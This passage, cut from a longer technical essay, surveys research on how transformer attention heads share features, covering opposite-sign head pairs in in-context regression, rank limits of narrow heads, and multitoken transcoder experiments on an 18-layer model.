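This makes a considerable difference to what two heads can hold. Suppose we require the pattern weights to be zero or positive, but allow a separate mixing matrix with negative entries for the OV circuits. Let $b_i$ be the pair of pattern weights for feature $i$ and $c_j$ the pair of OV weights for feature $j$, so that the coefficient of $A_i X W_j$ is $b_i \cdot c_j$. With three features, all three $b_i$ lie within a quarter circle, and the middle one is a positive combination of the other two, say $b_2 = \alpha b_1 + \beta b_3$. Then

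$$b_2 \cdot c_2 = \alpha\,(b_1 \cdot c_2) + \beta\,(b_3 \cdot c_2)$$

Feature 2 works only if the left side is positive, so at least one of the interference terms on the right must be positive too. Two heads without negative attention can therefore hold only two features without positive interference, whereas opposite pairs allow four. A negative bias could still remove an interference term that is smaller than the signal, so storing three features isn't impossible. But the free negative overlaps that make the pentagon attractive are mostly gone. (Two softmax heads with opposite OV circuits can act like one head with negative attention, because their outputs subtract. That uses up a second head, which is the resource the model is trying to save.)

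The random residual stream may also make interference more common than in text. Every token in the toy model contains random numbers that any OV matrix can read. In a language model, a head might have one rule that reads "France" and another that reads "keep". When the head attends to "France", the second rule's OV circuit may have nothing to move. $A_1 X W_2$ is then zero without any special arrangement of the heads, so the same head can handle both rules.

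Real features may also coincide more often than independent random patterns do. If two features attend to the same tokens from the same destinations, $A_1$ and $A_2$ are nearly equal, so the interference term $A_1 X W_2$ is close to the correct term $A_2 X W_2$ and helps. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows something similar in storage models, where correlated features can be arranged so that much of the interference adds to the signal and a ReLU only has to remove the rest. If attentional features in text are strongly correlated, their best arrangement could look very different from a pentagon.

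The model is therefore good evidence that sharing heads can be the best compromise when a layer must combine known patterns linearly. It is weak evidence that trained attention shares heads this way, because none of the attention patterns in the experiment came from training. The idea has still been influential. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues use the same mixing of patterns in multitoken transcoders, a tool for studying language models. Luger and colleagues are unsure whether Anthropic's toy models capture anything that happens in real heads. A more direct test would train two ordinary softmax heads, with only tokens as input, to reproduce the output of five known heads, then check whether the five features still spread across both.

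## Two heads of opposite sign in in-context linear regression

Two softmax heads with opposite outputs can imitate the negative attention of the five-feature model. He, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* that small transformers learn such pairs when trained on linear regression.

The task is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a rule from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Each prompt contains 40 examples of an unknown linear rule, followed by the query, a new input without its answer. An input $x$ consists of five random numbers. Its answer $y$ is $\beta \cdot x$, which has a variance of 1, plus noise with a variance of 0.1. The coefficients $\beta$ change from prompt to prompt, so the model can't memorise them.

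The model has one layer of softmax attention and no positional information. Each example is one token containing its input and answer, and the query token has a 0 in place of the answer. The query attends to the 40 examples but not to itself, and the prediction is the number the heads write into its answer slot. Every head is as wide as the residual stream, so head dimension isn't a constraint. He et al. trained models with one to four heads from random weights to minimise squared error, for 500,000 steps of 256 prompts each.

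### The weights that training finds

After training, only two numbers matter in each head. The QK circuit multiplies the dot product of the query $q$ and each example's input by a score scale $w$. The OV circuit ignores the inputs and multiplies the weighted average of the answers by an output weight $\mu$. The prediction is therefore

$$\hat{y} = \sum_h \mu_h\, f(w_h), \qquad f(w) = \frac{\sum_j y_j\, e^{w\, x_j \cdot q}}{\sum_j e^{w\, x_j \cdot q}}$$

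A head with a positive $w$ attends more to examples that resemble the query, and a head with a negative $w$ attends more to examples that point in the opposite direction. Within each head, $w$ and $\mu$ had the same sign.

| Heads | Score scales | Output weights | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.42 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.13 and −0.13 | 3.5 and −3.5 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.13, −0.13, −0.13 and 0 | 3.5, two that total −3.5, and 0 | 0.22 |

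The heads split into a positive and a negative group, and their output weights sum to approximately zero. In the four-head model, two negative heads together did what one could do, and the contribution of the fourth, which He and colleagues call a dummy head, shrank to zero. Whether a dummy head appears depends on randomness in training. Cui, Ren and colleagues (2025) had also compared one head with several on this task in *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention*. According to He and colleagues, that earlier team had already noticed that the heads have opposite signs and that using more than two brings no improvement.

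The paper plots the test errors as curves. The losses in the table come from putting the learned weights into its approximate formula,

$$\text{loss} \approx \sigma^2 + \Big(1 - \sum_h \mu_h w_h\Big)^2 + \frac{1+\sigma^2}{L} \sum_{h,h'} \mu_h \mu_{h'}\, e^{d\, w_h w_{h'}}$$

where $L = 40$ is the number of examples, $d = 5$ is the number of inputs and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ is the variance of the noise. Always predicting 0 would give a loss of 1.1, and even a model that knew $\beta$ would have a loss of 0.1. Of the avoidable error, one head leaves 0.28 and two heads leave 0.12. The formula is more accurate for small score scales, so the one-head figure is the rougher of the two.

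### How the pair cancels

When $w$ is small, we can replace $e^{w\,x_j \cdot q}$ with $1 + w\,x_j \cdot q$. The numerator of $f(w)$, divided by $L$, is then the average answer $\bar{y}$ plus $w$ times the average of $y_j\,x_j \cdot q$. The denominator, divided by $L$, is $1 + w\,\bar{x} \cdot q$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average input. To first order, their ratio is

$$f(w) \approx \bar{y} + w\, c \cdot q, \qquad c = \frac{1}{L}\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})\, y_j$$

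The vector $c$ is the covariance between the inputs and the answers. With independent inputs of variance 1, it estimates $\beta$, so $c \cdot q$ is the prediction we want. The average answer $\bar{y}$ does not help, because the rule has no constant term.

The full expansion also has terms in $w^2$, $w^3$ and so on. Changing the sign of $w$ leaves the average and the even-order terms the same and reverses the odd ones. If we subtract one head from the other, only the odd terms remain:

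$$\mu f(w) - \mu f(-w) = 2\mu w\, c \cdot q + \text{terms in } \mu w^3,\ \mu w^5, \dots$$

With $2\mu w = 1$, the pair predicts $c \cdot q$. One step of gradient descent on the prompt's examples gives the same prediction, starting from zero coefficients and with the inputs' mean subtracted. The trained pair has $2\mu w \approx 0.89$, and the optimum in the approximate formula is 0.88. The optimum is slightly below 1 because $c$ is a noisy estimate.

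A prompt with two examples and one scalar input, $x = (2, 0)$ and $y = (2, 0)$, follows the rule $y = x$. The average answer and the covariance are both 1. With score scales of ±0.1 and output weights of ±5, a query of 1 gives the first example a score of 0.2 in the positive head and −0.2 in the negative head. Its attention weights are therefore 0.55 and 0.45, respectively, so the heads write $5 \times 1.10 = 5.50$ and $-5 \times 0.90 = -4.50$.

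| Query | Positive head | Negative head | Prediction | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | −5.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.50 | −4.50 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.99 | −4.01 | 1.97 | 2 |
| 10 | 8.81 | −1.19 | 7.62 | 10 |

The error at 10 comes from the remaining odd terms. Halving the score scales and doubling the output weights improves the prediction there to 9.24. With $2\mu w$ fixed, the unwanted terms keep shrinking as $w$ gets smaller, so the best pair has a score scale close to zero and very large output weights. Training moves in this direction, with the score scales first rising and then falling while the output weights keep growing. The value of 0.13 therefore depends mostly on when training stopped, and He and colleagues say that it varies with settings such as the learning rate.

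The signs arise during training. Early on, one part of the gradient pushes each head's $w$ and $\mu$ towards the same sign. Another part changes all the output weights by the same amount until they sum to zero.

### Removing one of the two heads

In the small example, removing the negative head leaves predictions of 5.50 and 5.99 for queries of 1 and 2, and removing the positive head leaves −4.50 and −4.01. Either way, the prediction is off by about 5 and rises only half as fast as it should.

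The offset and the loss of half the slope are separate kinds of damage, and only the second concerns the relation between query and answer. Replacing the negative head's output with its average for this prompt, which is −5 over queries spread evenly around zero, removes the offset. The predictions become 0.50 and 0.99, so each head supplies half of the answer. The average must come from the same prompt. Over many prompts, the average answers are negative as often as positive, so a head's overall average output is zero, and the usual form of average ablation is the same as setting the head to zero.

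We can estimate from the approximate formula that ablating one head of the trained two-head model raises the loss from 0.22 to 0.76. A model trained with a single head from the start has a loss of about 0.38. Most of the increase from ablation therefore occurs because the remaining head's weights were trained to work with the other head, and a single head with different weights could avoid much of this increase.

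### What one head can't do

If the query is zero, all scores are zero whatever the QK circuit, so a head averages all the answers equally and writes $\mu\bar{y}$. The correct output is 0, so a single head of the trained form is wrong whenever the average answer $\bar{y}$ is nonzero, unless $\mu = 0$ and the head always outputs zero. Two heads get this case right if their output weights sum to zero.

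For other queries, a single head trades off two kinds of error. With a score scale of 0.13, it would need an output weight of about 7.7 to get the slope right. The average answer in a prompt typically differs from zero by about 0.17, and multiplying that by 7.7 gives an error of 1.3, which is larger than most of the answers. A larger score scale allows a smaller output weight but concentrates attention on fewer examples. According to the approximate formula, a head with a scale of 0.52 is about as noisy as an equal average over 10 examples, instead of the 40 in the prompt.

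Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, derived the best compromise, a score scale of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.45 here. If we put it into the formula and write $r = (1+\sigma^2)\,d/L$, the lowest avoidable errors are

$$\text{one head: } \frac{e\,r}{1 + e\,r} \qquad\qquad \text{two heads: } \frac{r}{1 + r}$$

where $e \approx 2.72$. One head therefore needs about 2.7 times as many examples to do as well as two, or 109 examples instead of 40. He and colleagues describe the single head as a nonparametric estimator, meaning one that averages the answers of similar examples without assuming a linear rule, and the pair as a parametric one with a better statistical rate. By this calculation the advantage is a constant factor, which is useful but less dramatic than a difference in rate.

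Both errors also vanish as the prompt gets longer. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) proves that, in this limit, the output of a single softmax head points in the same direction as a step of gradient descent. The underlying reason, given in *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026), is that weighting normally distributed inputs by $e^{w\,x \cdot q}$ shifts their average by an amount exactly proportional to $w$, so all the higher-order terms disappear. The average answer also goes to zero, because the inputs have a mean of zero. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) uses the same limit to compare how softmax and linear attention train.

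So for this data, one head falls short only because prompts are finite. But when the answers in a prompt don't average to zero, a longer prompt doesn't remove the need for a second head. If we repeat the two examples in the table a million times, every softmax average stays the same, and the positive head alone still predicts 5.50 for a query of 1.

### Why further heads add nothing

The approximate formula also explains why three or four heads do no better than two. Expanding the exponential turns its last term into a sum of squares:

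$$\frac{1+\sigma^2}{L} \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{d^k}{k!} \Big(\sum_h \mu_h w_h^k\Big)^2$$

The $k = 0$ square is zero if the output weights sum to zero. The $k = 1$ square is unavoidable because it contains the same sum $\sum_h \mu_h w_h$ that must be close to 1 for the slope to be right. The remaining squares are never negative, and with two opposite heads, reducing $w$ makes them as small as we like. The lowest possible loss is therefore 0.221 for two or more heads, and the trained pair is within 0.001 of it. He et al. prove optimality only among models whose heads have equal or opposite score scales, but for the approximate loss this argument also covers scales of unequal size.

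The signs needn't be exactly opposite. A second head with a score scale of zero would average all the answers equally, so subtracting its output would also remove $\bar{y}$. The even-order terms would remain, and the first head would have to supply the whole slope, so this arrangement needs twice the output weight for the same score scale. It approaches the same minimum as $w$ goes to zero, but more slowly.

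The formula slightly underestimates the loss, since an exact calculation for ordinary gradient descent with the best step size gives 0.24. Ridge regression, the optimal method for this task, also corrects for chance correlations among the inputs and has a loss of about 0.11. He and colleagues call the pair nearly optimal "up to a proportional factor", which here is about two. Adding more heads of this form can't reduce the loss to that of ridge regression.

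### Softmax or a shortage of heads

The models with three and four heads still used opposite signs, even though they had more heads than they needed. In the skip-trigram models, by contrast, heads shared rules when there were more rules than heads. The regression models compute only one relation, and they need two heads for it because a single softmax head is limited in what it can express.

The heads take opposite signs because the average answer is always part of a head's output. A head's attention weights sum to 1, and for small scores they are all close to $1/L$. This does not require the exponential function. He and colleagues replaced the exponential in two-head models with $1 + Cx$, $(1 + Cx)^2$ and $1 + \tanh x$, while still dividing by the total. These functions are all close to a positive constant for small scores, and every model learned a positive and a negative head. The models'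 effective step sizes were between 0.88 and 1.01.

Linear attention drops the softmax. Each example's weight is its score divided by a fixed number, so it can be negative and there is no constant to remove. One linear head is enough for the regression task, and the softmax pair approximates it by subtracting one head's weights from the other's. For a query of 1 in the small example, the combined weights, including the factor of 5, are 0.498 for the first example and −0.498 for the second. More generally, He and colleagues show that $2H$ softmax heads can approximate any $H$ linear heads if the tokens average to zero.

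This takes twice as many heads, but the softmax pair handles longer prompts better. Softmax divides by the right total automatically, whereas the linear head learns to divide by 40, the number of examples in each training prompt. With more than 40 examples, the linear head's error rises, while the error of the softmax models keeps falling up to 100 examples, the longest prompts tested.

The cancelling heads in the skip-trigram model also have opposite outputs, but in that model the direct path could replace the first head. It can't here, because it receives only the query and the unwanted average depends on the examples, so another head is needed to remove that average.

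Training may not find a solution even when the model can express it. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) points out that two heads with a ReLU in place of the softmax can reproduce a linear head exactly, since $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x) = x$. In its experiments, transformers learned to imitate a method for improving decisions from rewards. After training on 100 tasks, the linear head scored 0.290 on average, one ReLU head scored 0.112, and two ReLU heads scored 0.055. Two softmax heads did slightly better than one, at 0.104 against 0.076, but both versions soon stopped improving with more training tasks. The neat pairs of heads in the regression models may therefore form partly because that task is simple.

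### Two rules in three heads

He and colleagues also trained models to predict two answers from six inputs. The first answer depends on inputs 1 to 4 and the second on inputs 3 to 6. With four heads, each answer got its own positive and negative head, and each pair ignored the two inputs that its answer didn't depend on. With two heads, a single pair predicted both answers and gave slightly more weight to the shared inputs.

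The three-head model managed to keep the two rules apart with one head fewer than two pairs require. All three heads contributed to both answers, and one of them was negative for the first answer and positive for the second. A simplified version of these weights looks like this, with score scales in units of a small number $\gamma$ and output weights in units of $1/(3\gamma)$:

| Head | Scale, inputs 1–2 | Scale, inputs 3–4 | Scale, inputs 5–6 | Output, first answer | Output, second answer |
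|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Both columns of output weights sum to zero, so the average answers cancel. To find how strongly an answer depends on a group of inputs, we multiply the scale by the output weight in each row, add the results and divide by 3. For the first answer, this gives 1 for inputs 1–2, 1 for inputs 3–4 and 0 for inputs 5–6. For the second, it gives 0, 1 and 1. Both answers are exact to first order. The even-order terms no longer cancel, but they shrink with $\gamma$.

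He and colleagues call this superposition and expect it whenever there are more than two heads but fewer than twice the number of rules. For any number of rules, each rule requires a set of output weights that sum to zero, and $H$ heads allow only $H - 1$ independent sets. Ten rules with independent sets of inputs therefore need at least 11 heads, and 11 are enough to first order, whereas a separate pair for each rule would take 20. This count is calculated from their equations and is not a result in the paper.

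The three-head model still has more heads than rules, so it isn't a case of attention superposition. The sharing in it has two causes. Each rule needs at least two heads because of the softmax, and adding a head would not change that. The two rules use the same heads because there are only three, and with a fourth, each rule gets its own heads.

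## Many narrow heads in place of one wide head

Every head in the regression models was as wide as the residual stream, but heads in language models are much narrower. GPT-3, for example, has a residual stream of 12,288 numbers and heads of width 128, so each QK circuit has a rank of at most 128, about 1% of full rank. If a relation between two positions needs a higher rank than that, one layer can only approximate it by combining heads, possibly very many.

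Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024) proved this for nearest-neighbour search in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, and strengthened part of the result in a revised version, *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers* (2025). The input is $N$ source vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a destination vector $y$, all unit vectors in $d$ dimensions. The correct output is the source closest to $y$, which is the one with the largest dot product with $y$ because $\lVert x - y\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,x \cdot y$. A single head of width $d$ can find it for any $N$. Its QK circuit is the identity matrix times a large number, so nearly all the attention goes to the closest source, and its OV circuit copies that source. The identity matrix has rank $d$, so a narrower head can't use this solution.

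### What a head of width 1 can see

For a small example, suppose each source holds one of the letters A, B, C and D together with a number. The destination holds a letter, and the rule is to fetch the number that comes with the matching letter. If the letters are orthogonal vectors, the natural score matrix has rank 4:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

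A head of width 1 scores each source with a product of two numbers, so it ranks the sources in one order, which each destination either keeps or reverses. When all four letters are present, only the first and last in this order can get the highest score. With the numbers in the first column below, the head separates A and B from C and D but can't distinguish A from B.

| Letter | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
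|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The three heads' scores add up to 3 for the matching letter and −1 for every other letter. A softmax depends only on differences between scores, so this is equivalent to 4 and 0, a multiple of the identity matrix. One head of width 3 could therefore implement the rule. The first two columns are also enough, since they give 2 to the match and 0 or −2 to the rest. Two dimensions are enough for any finite number of letters if their vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, but with 100 letters and vectors of length 1, the match scores only 0.002 higher than the nearest other letters.

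### Why the scores don't add

Three separate heads of width 1 each apply their own softmax, and only their outputs are summed, so a source contributes if at least one head attends to it. One wide head instead adds the scores before applying softmax. Since $e^{s_1 + s_2} = e^{s_1} e^{s_2}$, this is equivalent to multiplying the separate heads' attention weights and then rescaling them, so a source needs weight in every head.

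Suppose the numbers for A, B, C and D are 8, 4, 0 and 2, the destination holds A, and the scores are large. Head 1 splits its attention evenly between A and B and writes their average, 6. Head 2 averages A and C and writes 4, and head 3 averages A and D and writes 5. The mean of the three outputs is 5, but a single head with the summed scores would give the right answer, 8.

A fourth head can fix this. If it attends equally to all four sources, it writes 3.5, and subtracting twice its output from the sum of the other three gives $15 - 7 = 8$. This works whatever the numbers are, but only for four sources, because the right output weights depend on how many sources there are. If the text contains only A and B, the same heads write 6, 8, 8 and 6, and the same weights give $22 - 12 = 10$.

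In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) notes that if scores did add linearly across heads, several heads would be equivalent to one head with their combined width. The separate softmaxes can also be an advantage. The proof for adding digits gave a task that two heads can do but one head can't, however wide. In *Two (narrow) Heads Are Better than (an Arbitrarily Wide) One*, Tesfaye (2026) finds a similar gap for a problem on directed graphs. Two-head models reliably learned to solve it on graphs with cycles, while one-head models struggled.

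Merging separate heads exactly into one softmax can require many more entries. The merged head has to use the product of the original denominators, so it needs an entry for every combination of one source from each head. *Exact Fusion of Softmax Attention Heads Can Require Exponentially Many Atoms* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some heads no smaller exact merger exists. In its example, 12 heads with two entries each use 24 entries in total, but a single equivalent head needs 4,096. A good approximation can need far fewer entries if the queries are limited in size. For the average of 16 such heads, suitably scaled, a constant is within 0.016 of the right output for all queries of length at most 1, although an exact copy needs 65,536 entries.

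### The lower bound for nearest-neighbour search

The main theorem covers a seemingly easy case with only two sources, which point in random directions at right angles to each other, and a random destination vector. The heads are more powerful than ordinary ones. Each reduces every source to $r$ numbers, but its attention pattern can be any function of those numbers and the destination, which allows for most ways of encoding position. The OV circuits can have full rank.

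The error $\epsilon$ is the expected squared distance between the output and the right source. Simply averaging the two sources gives an error of 0.5. To get an error below about $1/d$, the number of heads must exceed

$$C \cdot 2^{\,d - (r+1)\log_2(2d/r)}$$

where $C$ is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. For a fixed error and large $d$, the requirement is roughly $(d/r)^{1/\epsilon}$ heads, which grows polynomially with $d/r$.

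We can't use the theorem to calculate how many heads a particular model needs, because its constants are unknown, but the exponent shows for which head widths the bound is meaningful. With $d = 64$, the exponent is 50 for heads of width 1, 28 for width 8 and 13 for width 16. For width 32 it is −2, so the bound is trivial once heads are half as wide as the input.

A second theorem covers wider heads, using a more complicated target that combines $2d^2 + 1$ nearest-neighbour problems with different biases. About that many full-width heads can approximate this target to any accuracy. With narrower heads, the error stays above 1/40 unless the number of heads or their output weights grow exponentially with $d - r$. Amsel and colleagues suspect that large weights don't help, but haven't proved it.

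With two sources, the answer depends only on the sign of $(x_1 - x_2) \cdot y$, so the proof of the main theorem only needs to study $\text{sign}(x \cdot y)$ for random unit vectors $x$ and $y$. The proof then splits this function into spherical harmonics, which generalise the sines and cosines of Fourier analysis to the sphere. The target has no preferred direction, so its variance is spread evenly over all the harmonics of a given frequency. It also jumps abruptly from −1 to +1, so high frequencies matter. A narrow head depends on $x$ along only a few directions, so it can match only a few harmonics at each frequency. The part of the target that the heads can't match remains as error.

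For heads of width 1 that copy what they read, each head can match one wave per frequency. The formulas in the proof then give the following numbers for $d = 64$ (even frequencies contribute nothing):

| Frequency | Share of the target's variance | Heads needed to match all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64 |
| 3 | 11% | 45,696 |
| 5 | 5% | 10,378,368 |

So 64 heads can capture most of the target, but capturing the next 11% takes tens of thousands. This is also why the theorem depends so strongly on the required accuracy.

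### Voting and a second layer

A head of width 1 that compares $x$ and $y$ along one random direction picks the right source slightly more than half the time (about 53% for $d = 64$, by the same formulas). The majority vote of enough such heads is almost always right, but a single attention layer can't take a majority vote. It only adds the heads' outputs, which gives a mixture of the two sources. The proportions vary from input to input, so no fixed output weights can turn the mixture into the right source.

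With a second layer, the model can take a majority vote among the narrow heads. Amsel and colleagues label one source +1 and the other −1. The first layer adds up the labels of the sources its heads choose, and the second layer attends to the source whose label has the same sign as the total. With two sources, on the order of $d^3/\epsilon^2$ heads of width 1 are enough, far fewer than a single layer needs when $\epsilon$ is small.

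They expect the size of any such construction to grow with the number of sources. They conjecture that no transformer of fixed size with heads narrower than $d$ can approximate the target for every $N$, regardless of its depth. If the conjecture is false, depth can fully compensate for narrow heads.

The labels don't seem to help much in trained models. The 2024 version reported dramatic improvements in three-layer models when extra position dimensions made room for the labels. The 2025 version found only a small improvement from six extra dimensions and described the construction as mainly of theoretical interest.

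### Experiments with trained models

The experiments use ordinary transformers, including MLP layers and normalisation, with $d = 64$ and 16 random vectors. For each vector, the model has to find the farthest one rather than the nearest, because the nearest would be the vector itself. Training used 100,000 batches of 256 examples. Amsel and colleagues varied the width of the heads and used up to 64 times as many heads as usual for each width.

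In one-layer models, only full-width heads (width 64) learned the task accurately. Even 128 heads of width 32 failed. The main theorem doesn't predict this failure, because its bound is trivial at that width. The full-width heads learned almost exactly the expected solution, a QK circuit close to the identity matrix times a large negative number.

Additional layers helped the narrow heads, but the best narrow-head model, with five layers of 128 heads of width 32, did no better than one layer with a single full-width head. This comparison leaves out some five-layer models that were hard to train. In two-layer models, narrow heads also became less accurate as the number of vectors increased, while full-width heads stayed accurate. These results fit the conjecture but don't prove it, because training may have missed better solutions.

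Width also mattered for in-context linear regression. Amsel and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers with a residual stream of 48 numbers on regression with 20 inputs. They kept the total width of the heads fixed, as standard implementations do, so models with more heads had narrower ones. Models with one or two heads per layer did much better than models with 8 or 16, plausibly because heads of width 6 or 3, unlike those of width 48 or 24, can't compare all 20 inputs at once. This is consistent with the advantage of two heads over one in the earlier regression models, where every head had full width.

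*Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (2020) separated the effect of the number of heads from the effect of their width. Adding heads eventually hurt performance when it made each head narrower, but every increase helped when the width of each head stayed the same.

### Splitting a fixed total width

On other tasks, many narrow heads do better than a few wide ones. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) fixes the total width at 128 and varies the number of heads from 1 to 128. With 128 heads of width 1, the model still learned to apply a sparse linear map. On a task with cellular automata, heads of width 1 learned much more slowly and ended with a slightly higher loss. The best models on both tasks had many narrow heads, but the smallest useful width depended on the task.

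Adler's analysis suggests why the results differ. In that model, a layer has to store relations, such as which token each token should attend to. There are more tokens than embedding dimensions, so the relations interfere, and the interference grows with the number of relations in a head. Splitting a fixed total width into more heads gives each head fewer relations, so the layer can store more of them in total. The main analysis replaces the softmax with a simpler rule that takes the highest score from any head, but the advantage of more heads also appeared in experiments with softmax attention.

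These heads divide up a list of relations, and each relation needs only one head. Nearest-neighbour search has no such list, because every direction matters for every query. More heads are therefore a good substitute for width when a layer has many separate relations to compute, but a poor one when it has a single high-rank relation.

*The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (2025) uses a synthetic target with an intrinsic dimension of 4. The error changed sharply between three heads and four. With fewer than four heads, each head had to encode several extreme values from the sequence, and the error grew as sequences got longer. The heads here also divide the values among themselves, so the need for four heads doesn't imply that any one value is spread over several heads.

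Splitting one wide head into many narrow ones seems to matter much less without a softmax. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) trained linear-attention models with 1 to 8 heads of width 8 to 64. The total size of the heads' internal memory explained 98% of the variance in log error. When this size was equal, more heads helped in only half of the comparisons.

### Heads required and heads used

These lower bounds don't carry over directly to language models. The nearest-neighbour theorem assumes vectors that are equally likely to point in any direction, while text is made of tokens from a finite set. The example of letters on a circle shows how much this difference can matter, although a real head would need enormous weights to match a large vocabulary in two dimensions. Amsel and colleagues list text-like inputs as an open problem.

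A task can require many heads without depending on any particular one. If 10,001 heads vote and each is right 53% of the time, removing one almost never changes the result, even though no small group could perform the task. Such a relation is spread over thousands of heads but isn't a shared feature in the strict sense used here.

As in the token-pair models, training can produce a model that depends on more heads than the task requires. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) trained 20 one-layer models with two heads, each large enough to sort on its own. Ablating one head made every model lose most of its accuracy. The second head may still have been useful, because all the two-head models could sort longer lists than they were trained on, while some one-head models with two layers could not.

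In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), models with two, three or four heads all learned to add five-digit numbers. With three heads, each head had a different attention pattern. With four, two heads had the same pattern, and ablating either raised the loss, so they seemed to split one task. Since two heads with the same pattern amount to one wider head, the pair may have given the model more dimensions for writing its results without changing which tokens it attended to.

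## Tests for shared features in an 18-layer language model

The attentional features in a language model aren't known in advance, so researchers have to find them before testing whether heads share them. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic learn features from the activity of an 18-layer transformer and compare two descriptions of an attention layer. One lets each feature use any mixture of the layer's heads, while the other restricts each feature to a single head. If features span several heads, the restricted description should be much worse.

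### A layer of replacement heads

The team first continued Anthropic's work from January 2024 on imitating an attention layer with a much wider one, hoping that each new head would hold one attentional feature. By 2025 they had settled on a penalty. It uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which tends to be small for matrices of low rank. Each head adds

$$\left(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\, \lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

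To see why $\beta$ must lie in this range, suppose each skip-trigram needs one singular value of 1 in each circuit. Two unrelated skip-trigrams in one head give both circuits a norm of 2, so the penalty is $4^\beta$. If they are in separate heads, the penalty is 1 per head, or 2 in total, which is less than $4^\beta$ when $\beta > 1/2$.

Induction heads should instead be kept whole. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, such as "Potter" after a second "Harry". This takes many dimensions in both the QK and OV circuits. If both circuits have rank 64 and $\beta = 0.75$, the penalty is 512 for a single head, but about 1,448 if the OV circuit is split across 64 heads, each with a full copy of the QK circuit. The penalty is therefore lower when a broad behaviour stays in one head, as long as $\beta < 1$.

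The replacement layer learned some recognisable skip-trigrams and some heads that appeared to do induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The team suspects their training setup caused this. They had many settings to choose and no clear metric for comparing them, so they turned to simpler experiments.

### How a multitoken transcoder works

A multitoken transcoder uses the attention patterns that the original heads produce on a text, rather than learning its own, and learns what information to move along them.

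First, an encoder reads the residual stream at every source token and computes an activation $a_f(x_j)$ for each feature $f$, which is zero in most cases. This works much like the encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that describes each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Second, the feature's head loading vector, which contains one number $m_{fh}$ per head, mixes the heads' patterns into a single pattern. The activation moves along this pattern from source to destination. Finally, a decoder multiplies the number that arrives by the feature's output direction $d_f$. Leaving out constant terms, the prediction at position $i$ is

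$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\sum_h m_{fh}\, A^h_{ij}\Big)\, a_f(x_j)$$

For example, suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on "France" and loadings of 0.5 on head 1 and 1 on head 2. If the two heads attend from "speak" to "France" with weights of 0.8 and 0.3, the mixed weight is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The decoder then writes 2.8 times the feature's output direction at "speak".

The mixture can also include an identity pattern, in which every token attends only to itself. A feature that relies entirely on this pattern doesn't move information between tokens. Many such features appeared when the team trained transcoders to predict the residual stream after the whole layer, including its MLP. Far fewer appeared when the transcoders predicted only the attention output.

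Each transcoder covers one layer and has 100,000 features. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the activations to keep few features active. A second penalty, usually much weaker, applies to negative values before the encoder's cutoff to stop features from becoming permanently inactive.

Many of the resulting features were easy to interpret. One attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Induction features loaded mainly on known induction heads, and several often had nearly identical loadings. Grouping the features by their loadings also revealed a cluster that seemed to track the current position in a sentence and another that probably helped predict delimiters.

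The team also tested whether the information a feature carries and the condition for moving it belong together. They trained an ordinary SAE and a second decoder that moved the SAE's features through single heads, interleaving the training steps on the same texts. Only the SAE's training shaped the features. These features were substantially harder to interpret than those of a transcoder trained as a whole, and they gave better reconstruction only when very few features were active and the error was high. This result supports treating the two parts as one attentional feature, but it doesn't show how many heads the feature uses.

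### Restricting each feature to one head

For the central comparison, Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders that could use only one entry of each feature's loading vector. At equal error, these single-head transcoders usually needed 2 to 4 times as many active features per token as ordinary ones. Their features also looked worse, since they more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated or didn't fit the feature's usual pattern.

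The team calls this "a moderate update for us towards attention superposition", though they use the stronger phrase "significant evidence" in the introduction to the same write-up. Part of their reasoning is that the transcoder mixes attention patterns exactly as the five-feature toy model does, so its success is some evidence for that model.

The single-head transcoder is a special case of the ordinary one, so with perfect training the ordinary transcoder would do at least as well even if no feature in the layer spanned two heads. Only the size of the gap between them can therefore be evidence of shared features, and we don't know how large the gap would be in a layer without any. Training may also contribute to the gap, because a feature that starts on the wrong head may not switch easily to the right one when only one loading can be active.

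### Redundancy, subtraction and broad behaviours

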